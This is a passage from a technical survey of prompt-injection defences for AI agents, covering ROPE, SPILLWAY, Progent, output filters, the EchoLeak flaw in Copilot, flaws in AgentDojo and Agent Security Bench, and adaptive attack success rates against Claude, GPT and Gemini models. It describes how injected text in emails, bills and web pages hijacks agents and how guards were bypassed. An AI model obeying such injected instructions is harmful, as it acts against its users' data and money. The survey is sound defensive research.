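| Any that the agent has read | 35.0% | 30.6% |

With Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, the system recovered the utility of the most permissive policy with almost no loss of security. With three cheaper models, 1.6–5.8% of attacks succeeded because those models loosened more rules than they should have. A developer can forbid the router from loosening any default. This reduced attack success to zero with every router, but with the cheaper ones the agent completed only 15.0–18.3% of harmless tasks.

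PlanGuard and ActGuard might let an agent pay a bill using a false account number. ROPE blocks the use of any account number that appears only in the bill, even if it is genuine. In one test, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payment failed for this reason. Of the 96 failed runs of harmless tasks in which ROPE blocked a call, 83 needed a value that appeared only in text an attacker could have written.

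### SPILLWAY's separate check on destinations

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) does not use the router. It treats deciding where an action may go and removing injected instructions as separate tasks. For the first task, it uses the structure of tool results. An email tool, for example, returns the sender in one field and the message in another, and injected instructions are usually in the message.

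SPILLWAY accepts a destination that the user named or that a read-only tool returned in an identity field, such as the sender of an email. It refuses a destination from an identity field if the same value also appears in free text. The assistant could therefore reply to the third supplier's email, but it normally couldn't write to an address that appears only in the body of the email. Some fixed exceptions cover destinations that the user described indirectly.

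A separate set of rules removes text that looks like an instruction before the agent reads it. A language model can reconsider most kinds of refusal by the destination check, but it can't approve a destination that appears in the removed text. Without the removal step, the model approved a transfer to an attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

The table gives averages over three agent models and AgentDojo's four suites.

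| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 41.7% | 30.5% |
| SPILLWAY | 52.2% | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| MELON | 52.6% | 31.4% | 9.4% |
| DRIFT | 46.0% | 45.3% | 1.6% |
| Progent | 43.7% | 37.1% | 3.1% |
| ROPE | 39.5% | 34.5% | 0.5% |

SPILLWAY needed less than one extra model call per task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ROPE, because ROPE's router was the agent's own model. Lim and colleagues reran ROPE on AgentDojo and AgentDyn with Claude Opus 4.8 as the router and GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Utility under attack was 46.8% with ROPE and 54.2% with SPILLWAY, and attack success was 1.5% with ROPE and zero with SPILLWAY. On the AgentDyn suites alone, ROPE's attack success rate averaged 1.8% in their tests, compared with the 0.3% that Ma and colleagues had reported with the same two models.

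The attack success rates count only actions sent to a destination the user never named, which favours a defence that checks destinations. But SPILLWAY's attack success rate on AgentDojo was also zero when Lim and colleagues included the other attacks. The cleaning rules recognise the format of AgentDojo's standard attack, so the gain in utility under attack may not carry over to other attacks. The destination check depends less on that format. It still stopped every attack when Lim and colleagues removed both the cleaning step and the model's second look at destinations, though they ran this test on only one agent model.

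An attacker who sends the email also controls the sender field, so the attacker's address would count as a permitted destination. Lim and colleagues tested 126 such cases and none succeeded, but this is weak evidence because only one had succeeded against the undefended agent.

### Removing private data from tool calls

A permitted recipient shouldn't necessarily receive everything the agent could send, such as the payroll file. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Minimizer checks the arguments of each tool call and removes private information that the task doesn't need. It is a language model, not a set of fixed rules, and it chooses what to remove based on the user's request, the tool's description and the proposed arguments.

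On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the Minimizer cut the attack success rate from 57.7% to 18.2%. It helped mainly against attacks that tried to send out personal details or other data irrelevant to the task. It helps less against attacks such as unwanted payments, where the action itself is the harm.

Benign utility fell from 83.0% to 70.0% because the Minimizer also removed details that the tasks needed. Bhagwatkar and colleagues then combined it with their Sanitizer, which had already reduced attack success to zero by itself. Adding the Minimizer only lowered benign utility, from 74.1% to 58.4%.

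### Restricting the web addresses an agent may open

An agent can also leak data through the web addresses it opens, so Chrome's code restricts addresses the model writes to what Parker calls "known, public URLs". An address the agent invented to carry private data should fail this check, because nobody would have published that address before.

The check can't stop every leak through browsing. If an attacker could make the agent choose one of 1,024 known pages, a single visit could reveal up to log₂(1,024) = 10 bits. That is slow for stealing a document but could be enough for a short code. The check also doesn't cover data that the agent types into a form or message on a site where it is allowed to act, though origin sets and user confirmations limit that route. Google hasn't said how Chrome decides that an address is known and public, or how often the check blocks a page that a user needs.

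Keeping a secret out of the model's input is safer still. Chrome's agent has no direct access to stored passwords, and the browser asks the user for permission before using its password manager to sign in.

### Scanning output for known secrets

As a last check, an application can search the finished answer for text that shouldn't leave. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an April 2026 study from the testing company Swept AI and the University of Michigan, gave a chatbot a system prompt with three secrets: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. An output filter blocked any answer that contained a piece of that prompt.

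A second language model acted as a hostile user. It sent ten messages per round and revised them based on the chatbot's replies. Both the attacker and the chatbot ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The study scored each leak from 0 to 1, with 0.30 for each secret, and classed a score of 0.9 or more as a critical leak.

| Defence | Round of first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
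| Instructions to protect secrets | 49 |
| Marking user input as data | 84 |
| Ranking system instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the input | 277 |
| Output filter | none in 500 |

The study reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks on configurations with an output filter, but it describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, three with the filter alone and three with all the defences together, which would total 30,000. When the researchers removed the filter from the combined defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The highest score among these was 0.1, too low to include a complete secret.

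The finding of zero leaks is less surprising because the filter and the scorer both searched for exact pieces of the system prompt. Both could have missed a secret that the chatbot reworded, encoded or spelled out one character at a time, as the study acknowledges. The result is good evidence that code can stop a model from repeating a known string, but weak evidence that it can stop the model from revealing the same information in other ways.

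An exact-match filter suits a password or access token, because the developer knows the string in advance and altering it will probably make it useless unless the recipient can reverse the change. The filter works less well for confidential documents. If the assistant writes that a contract is worth "about forty-eight thousand pounds", a search for "£48,200" finds nothing, but the recipient still learns roughly what the contract is worth. Adding every figure in the company's files to the filter would block much ordinary correspondence. The study reports no false positive rate.

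The attacks also came directly from the user, and the chatbot had no tools. Like Ramakrishnan and Balaji's response check, a filter on the final answer would run only after an agent had sent an email or search query. The same code could scan the arguments of each tool call before the call runs, but the study didn't test this.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why the ways data can leave an agent need careful attention. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. The flaw, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, would have let an outsider obtain such data by sending an employee an email, without the employee having to click on anything.

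Copilot already had several defences. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed links to outside sites from answers, and a browser policy limited the sites from which the page could load content. Aim Security's researchers found that an attacker could still have bypassed these defences and obtained information from whatever Copilot retrieved for the employee, including private messages and internal documents. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't need to install anything, and said it knew of no customers who had been affected.

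Two of the three defences were fixed rules. Code applies a rule the same way every time, so a gap in the rule can let the same attack through every time. The case also shows that it is hard to decide where to put the checks. Costa and colleagues treat a reply to the user as harmless by default and check only tool calls, though FIDES can check replies too. If displaying a reply can make the browser contact another site, the reply needs the same check as an email.

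### Mistakes in rules and labels

Someone has to decide what to trust before any of this code can run. Narisetty and colleagues consider this step underspecified in current designs. They warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it or if a user pastes it into a request.

The rules can also be wrong. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies, and writing them by hand is error-prone. Having a language model write them saves work, but the model may allow too much if the request is vague. The solver can't detect this because it compares the new rules with the old ones, not with what the user wanted.

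ROPE's guarantee requires a complete list of the tools and arguments that could cause harm, and any argument the developer leaves out has no protection. The platform must also identify senders truthfully and protect the records that ROPE relies on. The agent itself could undermine those records, for example by saving an attacker's account number to the list of approved payees in one task and relying on that list in the next. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues require any value the agent writes to a trusted record to pass a rule at least as strict as every rule that will later rely on it.

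The preparation may still be manageable. For AgentDojo, SPILLWAY uses 54 verb prefixes to classify tools and 19 argument names to find destinations, and it needed only six more argument names for AgentDyn. A company with hundreds of inconsistently named internal tools would have more to prepare and would have to update the lists whenever a tool changed.

### Harm through permitted actions

Even correct rules leave room for harm, because an attacker can misuse an action that the task requires. Ma and colleagues examined all 51 static attacks that succeeded against ROPE on AgentDojo and AgentDyn:

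- In 23, the agent recommended a hotel that the attacker was promoting. This needed no tool call.
- In 21, the agent put the attacker's content into an otherwise permitted action, such as sending a phishing link to a colleague the user had named.
- In seven, the user had left a sensitive value to text that the attacker could write.

None of these broke ROPE's guarantee, which covers only arguments that must come from a trusted origin. The body of an email usually has no such restriction, because the agent has to compose it.

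An attacker may also be able to exploit a choice between trusted values. The attacker couldn't add a new account, but if the company's records contain two genuine suppliers, an injection could make the assistant pay the wrong one. ROPE would allow the payment because it would find the account number in a protected record.

The false price on the third supplier's page remains a problem for a similar reason. Progent would allow the email because the manager is a permitted recipient. CaMeL and FIDES could record that the price came from an untrusted page, but a policy that rejected every email containing untrusted text would also block the comparison the employee asked for. SPILLWAY would check the address but not the price. Detecting the error would require a reliable second source for the price, such as a signed quote.

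## The attack cases and benchmarks used to test these defences

Researchers have measured most of these defences on a handful of simulated tests. These differ in task length, the attacker's goal and what counts as success, so the same defence can do well on one and badly on another.

### What each test contains

| Test | Tasks and tools | Attack cases | Attacker's goal | What counts as a successful attack |
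|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | One tool result per case, fixed in advance | 1,054 | Direct harm or data theft | The agent follows the injected instruction |
| Agent Security Bench | Requests that the agent splits into at least two stages | 400 | Use of a tool that the attacker supplies | The agent calls that tool |
| τ-bench with added attacks | Conversations that require tools | | Data theft | The agent follows the injected instruction |
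| AgentDojo | 97 tasks in an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank, with 11–28 tools each | 629 or 949 | Payments, bookings, messages, deletions and data theft | Code finds that the agent achieved the goal |
| AgentDyn | 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, with 27–39 tools each | 560 | 28 goals that don't depend on who the user is | As in AgentDojo |
| NetInjectBench | 130 network-maintenance scenarios with six mock tools | 80 per model | An unapproved change, or exposure of the network's layout | The call that finally runs is unsafe |

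In the first five tests, the injected text reaches the agent in a tool result. In NetInjectBench, it is in a ticket, alert or log that the agent receives along with the task.

AgentDojo simulates whole applications. Its office workspace, for example, has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, with placeholders where an attack can insert text. Debenedetti and colleagues recorded the tool calls that each user task requires, which helps testers put the injection somewhere the agent will read it. After each run, code checks the agent's answer and what changed in the applications. The researchers didn't use a language model as the judge, because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

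InjecAgent is much simpler because the agent receives one prepared tool result and doesn't have to plan a task. It doesn't measure utility, so a defence that blocked every tool call would get a perfect score. It also leaves little room for improvement with some models. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that, without a defence, GPT-4o followed 8.3% of the basic injections and only 3.8% of a more forceful version, while Llama 3.3 70B followed 69.3% and 93.0%. They suspect that developers have trained some newer models to ignore blatant attacks. They also found that some injected requests could pass for ordinary content, which makes it unclear what the agent should have done.

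τ-bench measures whether agents can finish realistic tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues added data-theft attacks to it using DoomArena, a framework for attaching attacks to existing tests. The tasks are hard enough to reveal a loss of utility, since GPT-4o completes only about half of them without a defence.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) includes 80 attacks, 40 harmless scenarios and ten scenarios in which a risky configuration change has genuine approval. The approved changes expose defences that are safe only because they refuse too much. Blocking the configuration tool altogether cut unsafe actions from 82.5% to 5.0%, but it also blocked every approved change. A gate that checked a trusted approval record allowed all the approved changes and no unsafe actions. That result follows largely from the design, because the attacker can claim approval in a ticket but can't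 alter the record. The test also stops after one tool call, so it doesn't cover injections in the result of a safe call.

### Why AgentDojo has two case counts

AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The first version, by Debenedetti and colleagues, had 629 pairs. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, lists 949 for version 1.2.1. The 320 extra pairs are all in the Workspace environment.

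| Environment | User tasks | Goals, first version | Cases, first version | Goals, version 1.2.1 | Cases, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 35 | 949 |

The 320 additional cases come from pairing each of the eight extra goals with 40 user tasks. These goals probably came from the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), a modified copy of AgentDojo. The institute wrote new Workspace goals that involve stealing large amounts of data, and AgentDojo's developers later merged them into the main version.

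The larger set can make the same agent look safer. *AgentDojo*'s documentation for Inspect, a framework for running AI tests, gives GPT-4o an attack success rate of 47.7% on the original leaderboard and 31.4% in the Inspect implementation, which uses version 1.2.1. Benign utility was 69% in both. Because 47.7% of the original 629 cases and 31.4% of the larger set's 949 are both about 300, the drop is roughly the size expected if hardly any of the added attacks succeeded. Other changes between the versions may have contributed.

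The overall attack success rate also depends on how results are averaged. In one of Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests, attacks on an undefended GPT-4o agent succeeded 60.6% of the time in Slack, 37.7% in Banking, 26.9% in Travel and 11.6% in Workspace. They report the plain average of the four environments, 34.2%. Counting each of the 949 cases equally would lower this to 23.3%, because well over half are in Workspace.

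Some results labelled "AgentDojo" cover only part of the benchmark. *SecPO* (2026), another training method, uses 80 pairs for its adaptive attacks, none from Banking. *Render Before Reading* uses 130 pairs for its static attacks.

### Overwritten data and strict scoring in AgentDojo

Bhagwatkar and colleagues audited the tests while evaluating their own defences. They found two flaws that made agents under attack look less useful than they were.

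In some AgentDojo tasks, the injected text replaced information that the agent needed. In one task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, but the injection overwrote the amount and the account number, so the agent could not have paid the bill even if it had ignored the injection. The corrected version keeps the bill intact and adds the injected text after it.

The scoring was also too strict in places. In one Slack task, the agent has to send Alice a summary of an article. The code checked that Alice had received exactly one new message. If the attacker's goal was also to send Alice a message, an agent that sent both messages was marked as failing the user's task, even though Alice had the summary. The corrected code checks for the right content instead.

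With GPT-4o and no defence, the two corrections raised utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. They also changed how the defences compare.

| Defence | Utility under attack, original | Utility under attack, corrected | Attack success, original | Attack success, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 72.2% | 34.2% | 34.3% |
| Repeating the user's request | 69.9% | 79.9% | 23.7% | 22.4% |
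| Spotlighting | 66.2% | 75.2% | 19.0% | 18.9% |
| Injection detector | 32.0% | 39.7% | 14.0% | 15.5% |
| Sanitizer | 68.0% | 72.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Sanitizer improved utility under attack by seven points in the original version, but by less than half a point in the corrected version. The Sanitizer is Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own defence, so they are unlikely to have chosen the corrections to favour it.

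Only the first correction clearly fixes an error. The second moves AgentDojo from Debenedetti and colleagues' definition of utility under attack, which excludes runs with side effects from the attacker, towards Wang and colleagues' looser definition.

Li and colleagues also object to where AgentDojo puts its injections. In one task, the user sends the agent to Dora's website, where the injected instruction is in the main text. Dora would have no reason to attack her own visitors, so a defence can't easily tell whether the instruction is hers. AgentDyn puts such an instruction in an advertising banner, which a stranger could realistically buy.

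### Forced tool choices in Agent Security Bench

In Agent Security Bench, the agent wrote a plan and chose tools for each stage. The test then added the attacker's tool to every stage, whether or not the agent had chosen it, and counted any use of that tool as a successful attack. Much of the measured attack success therefore came from the test adding the tool itself.

When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from a list that still included the attacker's tool, attack success with GPT-4o fell from 67.5% without a defence to 9.3%. Their summary reports a fall from 73.6% to 9.3% and describes both figures as results without a defence, but in their detailed results 73.6% is the figure for a defence that marks text with delimiters.

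The drop was much smaller with Llama 3.3 70B, from 62.6% to 52.9%. This model tended to call every available tool at every stage, which would include the attacker's. If so, even the corrected rate is a poor measure of how often the model obeys injected text.

The same habit gave Llama a perfect benign utility score, because the test checks only whether the agent called the expected tools, not the order of the calls. The tools also take no arguments and return fixed answers. The correction didn't change this scoring.

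If Progent's developers used the original version of this test, part of Progent's fall from 70.3% to 3.9% may come from blocking tools that the test had selected. Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise against using results from Agent Security Bench or InjecAgent in future security evaluations, and suggest their corrected AgentDojo instead.

### Legitimate instructions in AgentDyn

AgentDojo's tool results rarely contain instructions that the agent should follow, so a filter can treat every instruction in them as an attack without making the agent fail many tasks. Fixing the agent's plan in advance also causes few failures, because few of AgentDojo's tasks require the agent to change its plan.

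Li and colleagues designed AgentDyn to remove both advantages. Every task includes at least one helpful third-party instruction in content the agent has to read to finish the task. For example, a checkout page might tell the agent to log in first. The tasks also average 7.1 steps and 3.2 applications, compared with 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications in AgentDojo.

Suppose the third supplier's site shows its quote only after the office assistant enters a code the site emails. If a filter removes the log-in notice, the assistant gets no explanation for the missing price. A plan based on the employee's request has no step for finding a code in the inbox, so a defence that enforces the plan may block the assistant from searching there.

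When there was no attack, an agent using GPT-4o completed 53.3% of AgentDyn's tasks without a defence, 10.0% with PIGuard and none with ProtectAI's detector. With Prompt Guard 2 it completed 60.0%, but this fell to 20.8% under attack, because the program discarded the whole tool result, including the helpful instruction. Li and colleagues found that Progent had difficulty setting permissions for AgentDyn's many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful.

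*AutoDojo* sorts the 60 requests by how much they leave open. Twelve leave the action itself open, 30 leave some of its details open, and only 18 specify both. A verifier that sees only the request therefore has little information to work with.

AgentDyn probably overstates the loss of utility for an ordinary office, where only some tasks depend on a stranger's instructions. Tool Filter lowered GPT-4o's benign utility from 83.0% to 73.1% on AgentDojo and from 53.3% to 8.3% on AgentDyn. If 30% of an office's tasks resembled AgentDyn's and the rest resembled AgentDojo's, the agent would complete about 54% of them with Tool Filter and 74% without it. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, but in practice an employee could approve some of the steps a plan left out.

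### Which attacks each defence has faced

In the table below, "alone" means a study reports a separate rate for that class of attack. "Mixed" means the class is part of an average over several attacker goals. "Indirect" means the study gives relevant evidence but no general rate. An empty cell means the tests in that row give no result for the class.

| Defence | Tests | Unwanted tool calls | Data theft | Changed arguments | Stored memory | Several steps |
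|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIS, TriShieldRAG, RAGuard, GuardRAG, Cordon-MAS | Questions with poisoned documents | | | | | |
| Spotlighting, Sanitizer | InjecAgent, τ-bench, AgentDojo | alone | alone | | | mixed |
| PlanGuard | InjecAgent | alone | alone | | | |
| PromptArmor, ParseData and CheckTool, Minimizer, Task Shield, MELON, IPIGuard, SIEVE, FIDES | AgentDojo | mixed | mixed | | | mixed |
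| Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard, Progent, CaMeL, DRIFT | AgentDojo, AgentDyn | mixed | mixed | | | mixed |
| ActGuard, ROPE, SPILLWAY | AgentDojo, AgentDyn | mixed | mixed | indirect | | mixed |
| ChannelGuard | A team of agents with a mock tool | | | | alone | |
| Approval gate | NetInjectBench | alone | | | | |

Changed arguments are the most worrying gap, because the tool call itself can look ordinary. The "indirect" entries are based on Wang and colleagues' test of ActGuard without argument tracing, Ma and colleagues' review of the attacks that got past ROPE, and Lim and colleagues' tests of sender-field cases on SPILLWAY.

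ChannelGuard's result for stored memory is weak evidence because only four of 300 memory attacks had succeeded without it. AgentDojo in its usual form can't easily provide stronger evidence. *SecPO*, for example, tests each injection in a fresh environment, so nothing an attacker leaves behind in one task can affect the next.

AgentDojo includes attacks whose goals take up to 20 steps, but one injected text usually states the whole goal. A defence that finds this text stops every step at once. This would be harder if the attacker divided the instructions among several documents.

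### What zero successes can show

Several of these defences have a measured attack success rate of zero. How much this means depends on the number of independent cases. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With 30 cases, a true rate of 9.5% would still produce a zero one time in 20.

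| Independent cases without a success | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 629 | 0.5% |
| 949 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to each of ChannelGuard's 30-case results. Small differences between defences are just as uncertain. For example, one defence might allow no attacks in 80 cases and another might allow three. A split that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time even if the two were equally good.

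Cases are often not independent. Shayoni and colleagues give an upper limit of 1.58% for the approval gate's zero in 240 cases, using a slightly more cautious formula than the one above. But the 240 cases are 80 scenarios, each run on three models. If the choice of model made no difference, the same formula with 80 cases would give 4.6%. The gate's code will block a change without approval every time, so the main risk is an incorrect approval record, which neither figure measures.

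Variants of the same attack also add less information than new attacks. *Render Before Reading* tries seven templates on each of its 130 pairs, for 910 trials in total. It counts an attack on a pair as successful if any template works, and calculates the success rate over the 130 pairs. If no attack succeeded, the upper limit on that rate would therefore be 2.3%, not the 0.3% that 910 independent trials would give. The same caution applies to the 847 cases that Ramakrishnan and Balaji built from 200 templates.

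A standard correction estimates how many independent cases a set is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *m* is the number of variants of each attack and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). Suppose a tester makes ten variants of each of 20 attacks and none of the 200 succeeds. If *r* is 0.5, the 200 cases give as much information as about 36 independent ones, and the upper limit is roughly 8% instead of 1.5%. If *r* is 1, they give only as much as 20, and the limit is 14%. The tester can't estimate *r* from these results, because every outcome is the same, and would have to use another set, such as the results for the undefended agent.

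AgentDojo's 949 cases combine 35 attacker goals with 97 user tasks, and most studies present every goal in the same standard format. AgentDyn also uses that format by default. Li and colleagues think developers have probably trained many newer models on it, so an attack success rate of zero may show only that a model recognises one familiar attack.

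## Results when the attacker adapts or tries again

A real attacker can try unfamiliar attacks, study the defence first, or change the text after a failed attempt. Just rewording an attack can get it past a defence, as it did with ChannelGuard's similarity check.

Narisetty and colleagues collected several cases in which a defence did well in some tests and badly in others. Attention Tracker, an injection detector, separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard tests. It missed 69% of injections on another test set, and all of them once the attacker adapted. Attack success rates were originally near zero for StruQ and SecAlign, two methods of training models to ignore injected instructions, but adaptive attacks later reached 80–100% against StruQ and 46–88% against SecAlign. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past twelve published defences,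 including spotlighting and Prompt Guard, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

Static tests are still useful for ruling out defences, because an attacker can reuse any old attack that a defence fails to stop, but passing these tests is much less informative.

### What an adaptive test has to state

Adaptive attackers differ widely in what they know, how many attempts they get and what they learn from each one, so their success rates are hard to interpret without those details.

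An attacker might know only that an agent reads a certain website, or might also know which defence protects the agent. The best-informed attacker also has the guard's instructions and the model's weights. Narisetty and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defence. This is reasonable for open guards such as Prompt Guard 2, which anyone can download and study, but more pessimistic for Chrome's Critic, since Google hasn't published the details.

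The number of attempts matters because most adaptive tests count a case as lost if any attempt succeeds. A defence that loses 10% of cases after one attempt at each may be much weaker than one that loses 10% after a hundred attempts at each. The limit on attempts should also be set per case, since 1,000 attempts on one case are a very different test from one attempt on each of 1,000 cases.

Feedback to the attacker can range from nothing to the guard's decision and the reasons for it. Suppose an attacker tries to make the office assistant email them a contract. They know the attack worked if the email arrives, but otherwise they can't tell whether a filter removed the instruction, a verifier blocked the call or the assistant never opened the page. Tests usually give the attacker more feedback than this. In the April 2026 study of output scanning, for example, the hostile user received every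 reply from the chatbot. That much feedback may be realistic, because an attacker may be able to buy the same product and practise on their own account.

### PromptArmor, the Sanitizer and Progent

PromptArmor and the Sanitizer both looked nearly perfect on static attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested them in three stages, starting with standard attacks. They retested the cases where the defence held, first with less obvious attacks and then with attacks that a language model revised using knowledge of the defence and feedback from earlier attempts.

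On AgentDojo's Slack suite, the attacker succeeded at one or more stages in 75.5% of cases against PromptArmor and 30.0% against the Sanitizer.

The Sanitizer's advantage is plausible because it rewrites text even when nothing has been flagged, whereas PromptArmor passes on any injected instruction its guard misses. But Bhagwatkar and colleagues developed the Sanitizer and may have configured it better than PromptArmor. Their 30.0% figure for the Sanitizer is the more convincing of the two because they had no reason to exaggerate their own defence's weakness.

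Slack was also the suite where static attacks succeeded most often against the undefended GPT-4o agent, so the cumulative rates might well be lower across all of AgentDojo.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that Progent's developers had not tried. Averaged over three runs, Progent cut mean attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack, written by hand to target Progent, succeeded 2.6% of the time.

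An attacker who knows both attacks can use the better one, so 4.2% is the more sensible minimum for the attack success rate in this set-up. The adaptive attack's lower rate suggests that the attack was weak or that the small model had trouble carrying it out. It doesn't show that adapting to Progent makes an attacker less successful.

The test covered one small model and one attack template, and the attacker had no access to the model's internals. Narisetty and colleagues left testing a stronger, automatically optimised attack for later work. They describe their result as consistent with the idea that fixed rules are harder for attackers to adapt to than filters, but not as proof of it.

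An attacker can keep rewording an instruction until a filter misses it, but against Progent the attacker must reach the goal using only tool calls that the rules allow.

The attacker can still look for a harmful call that the rules permit, or try to mislead the model that updates the rules. Progent's developers tested adaptive attacks on that model. But Narisetty and colleagues found no standard adaptive test applied across Progent, CaMeL, FIDES and similar designs. Researchers also haven't agreed on what it means to optimise an attack against a defence that is ordinary code rather than a language model.

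The Sanitizer's 30.0% and Progent's 2.6% don't show which defence is better, because the two tests used different attacks and tasks, and the Sanitizer faced a much more persistent attacker.

### One try, ten tries and a hundred

Narisetty and colleagues also quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in a test by the security company Gray Swan. Indirect injections succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

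If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If attempts were independent, *p* = 4.7% would give a success rate of about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates are lower, especially at a hundred, which means that some cases are much harder to attack than others. Attacks succeed early on the easy cases, so later attempts are increasingly spent on the hard ones. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better than the independent estimate, so the differences between cases must be large enough to outweigh any learning.

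The table compares the measured rates with three invented explanations.

| | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured for Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | |
| All cases equally vulnerable | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| 63% of cases fall at 7.5% per try, the rest never | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 63% |
| 60% of cases fall at 7.8% per try, the rest at 0.08% | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 82% |

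The last two rows both fit the measurements closely, but they differ by 19 points at 1,000 tries. A developer can't tell from a test that stops at 100 tries whether the remaining 37% of cases are safe or would just take more tries to break.

The average for a single try also doesn't show how exposed a particular agent may be. In the third row, an attack on a vulnerable case has a 7.5% chance of succeeding on the first try and a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. If the office assistant's weekly visit to the third supplier's page were one of these cases, the attacker would have a better-than-even chance of succeeding within ten weeks.

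### Developers' recent figures and outside tests

In February 2026, Anthropic published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 with and without safeguards. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts against the model succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

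The safeguards helped, but a persistent attacker still succeeded in more than half of the cases. Results also varied so much by type of work that a single figure for Opus 4.6 would be nearly meaningless. An office assistant that clicks through a supplier's website resembles the second test more than the first.

Newer Claude models have done much better. The Decoder reports these success rates from a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts.

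| Model | Attack success after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

No attacks succeeded against Opus 5, released in July 2026, across 129 browser scenarios either. If the scenarios were independent, a true attack success rate of up to 2.3% would be compatible with that result. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights, described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect injection.

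*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 figures for GPT-6 Sol, which give a robustness of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The model was far weaker against indirect injection, the kind an agent meets in retrieved text, with a failure rate of 2.87% compared with 0.01% for direct injection. The 2.87% can't be ranked against Opus 5's 2.0% because success rates depend on the test cases and the number of attempts allowed. Both the Anthropic and OpenAI figures are for models older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

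How well Gemini models resist prompt injection depends heavily on whether the attacker can adapt. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from Gray Swan's public contest succeed less than 1% of the time when testers reuse them on recent Gemini models without adapting them. In the researchers' own adaptive test in November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon, with its outer defences off, resisted in 87% of cases after 150 queries and 66% after the full budget. None of the other six models resisted in more than 10% of cases after the full budget. The attacker tried to trigger unrelated tool calls that need not cause harm, so a model's training against doing damage would have protected it less than in a test with obviously malicious goals.

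Outside testers have also found attacks that work on current models in more realistic settings. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company that shares its name with the defence. It has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection, although the benchmark uses fixed checks to decide whether an attack worked.

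The clearest recent example of a defence failing after a perfect test result is Auto Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Auto Mode replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. Heaton (2026) recounts in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test it on 72 scenarios, ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, then made a targeted attack that succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time on a small sample.

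Zero successes in 720 independent runs would put the upper limit on the true rate at 0.4%, or at 4.1% if running each scenario ten times added no information. Rehberger's result doesn't contradict either limit, because both apply only to attacks like those in the test, and an attacker can choose a different one. More repetitions of the same 72 scenarios would have lowered the calculated limit but wouldn't have helped the tester find Rehberger's attack.

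### Raising the attacker's cost and limiting the harm

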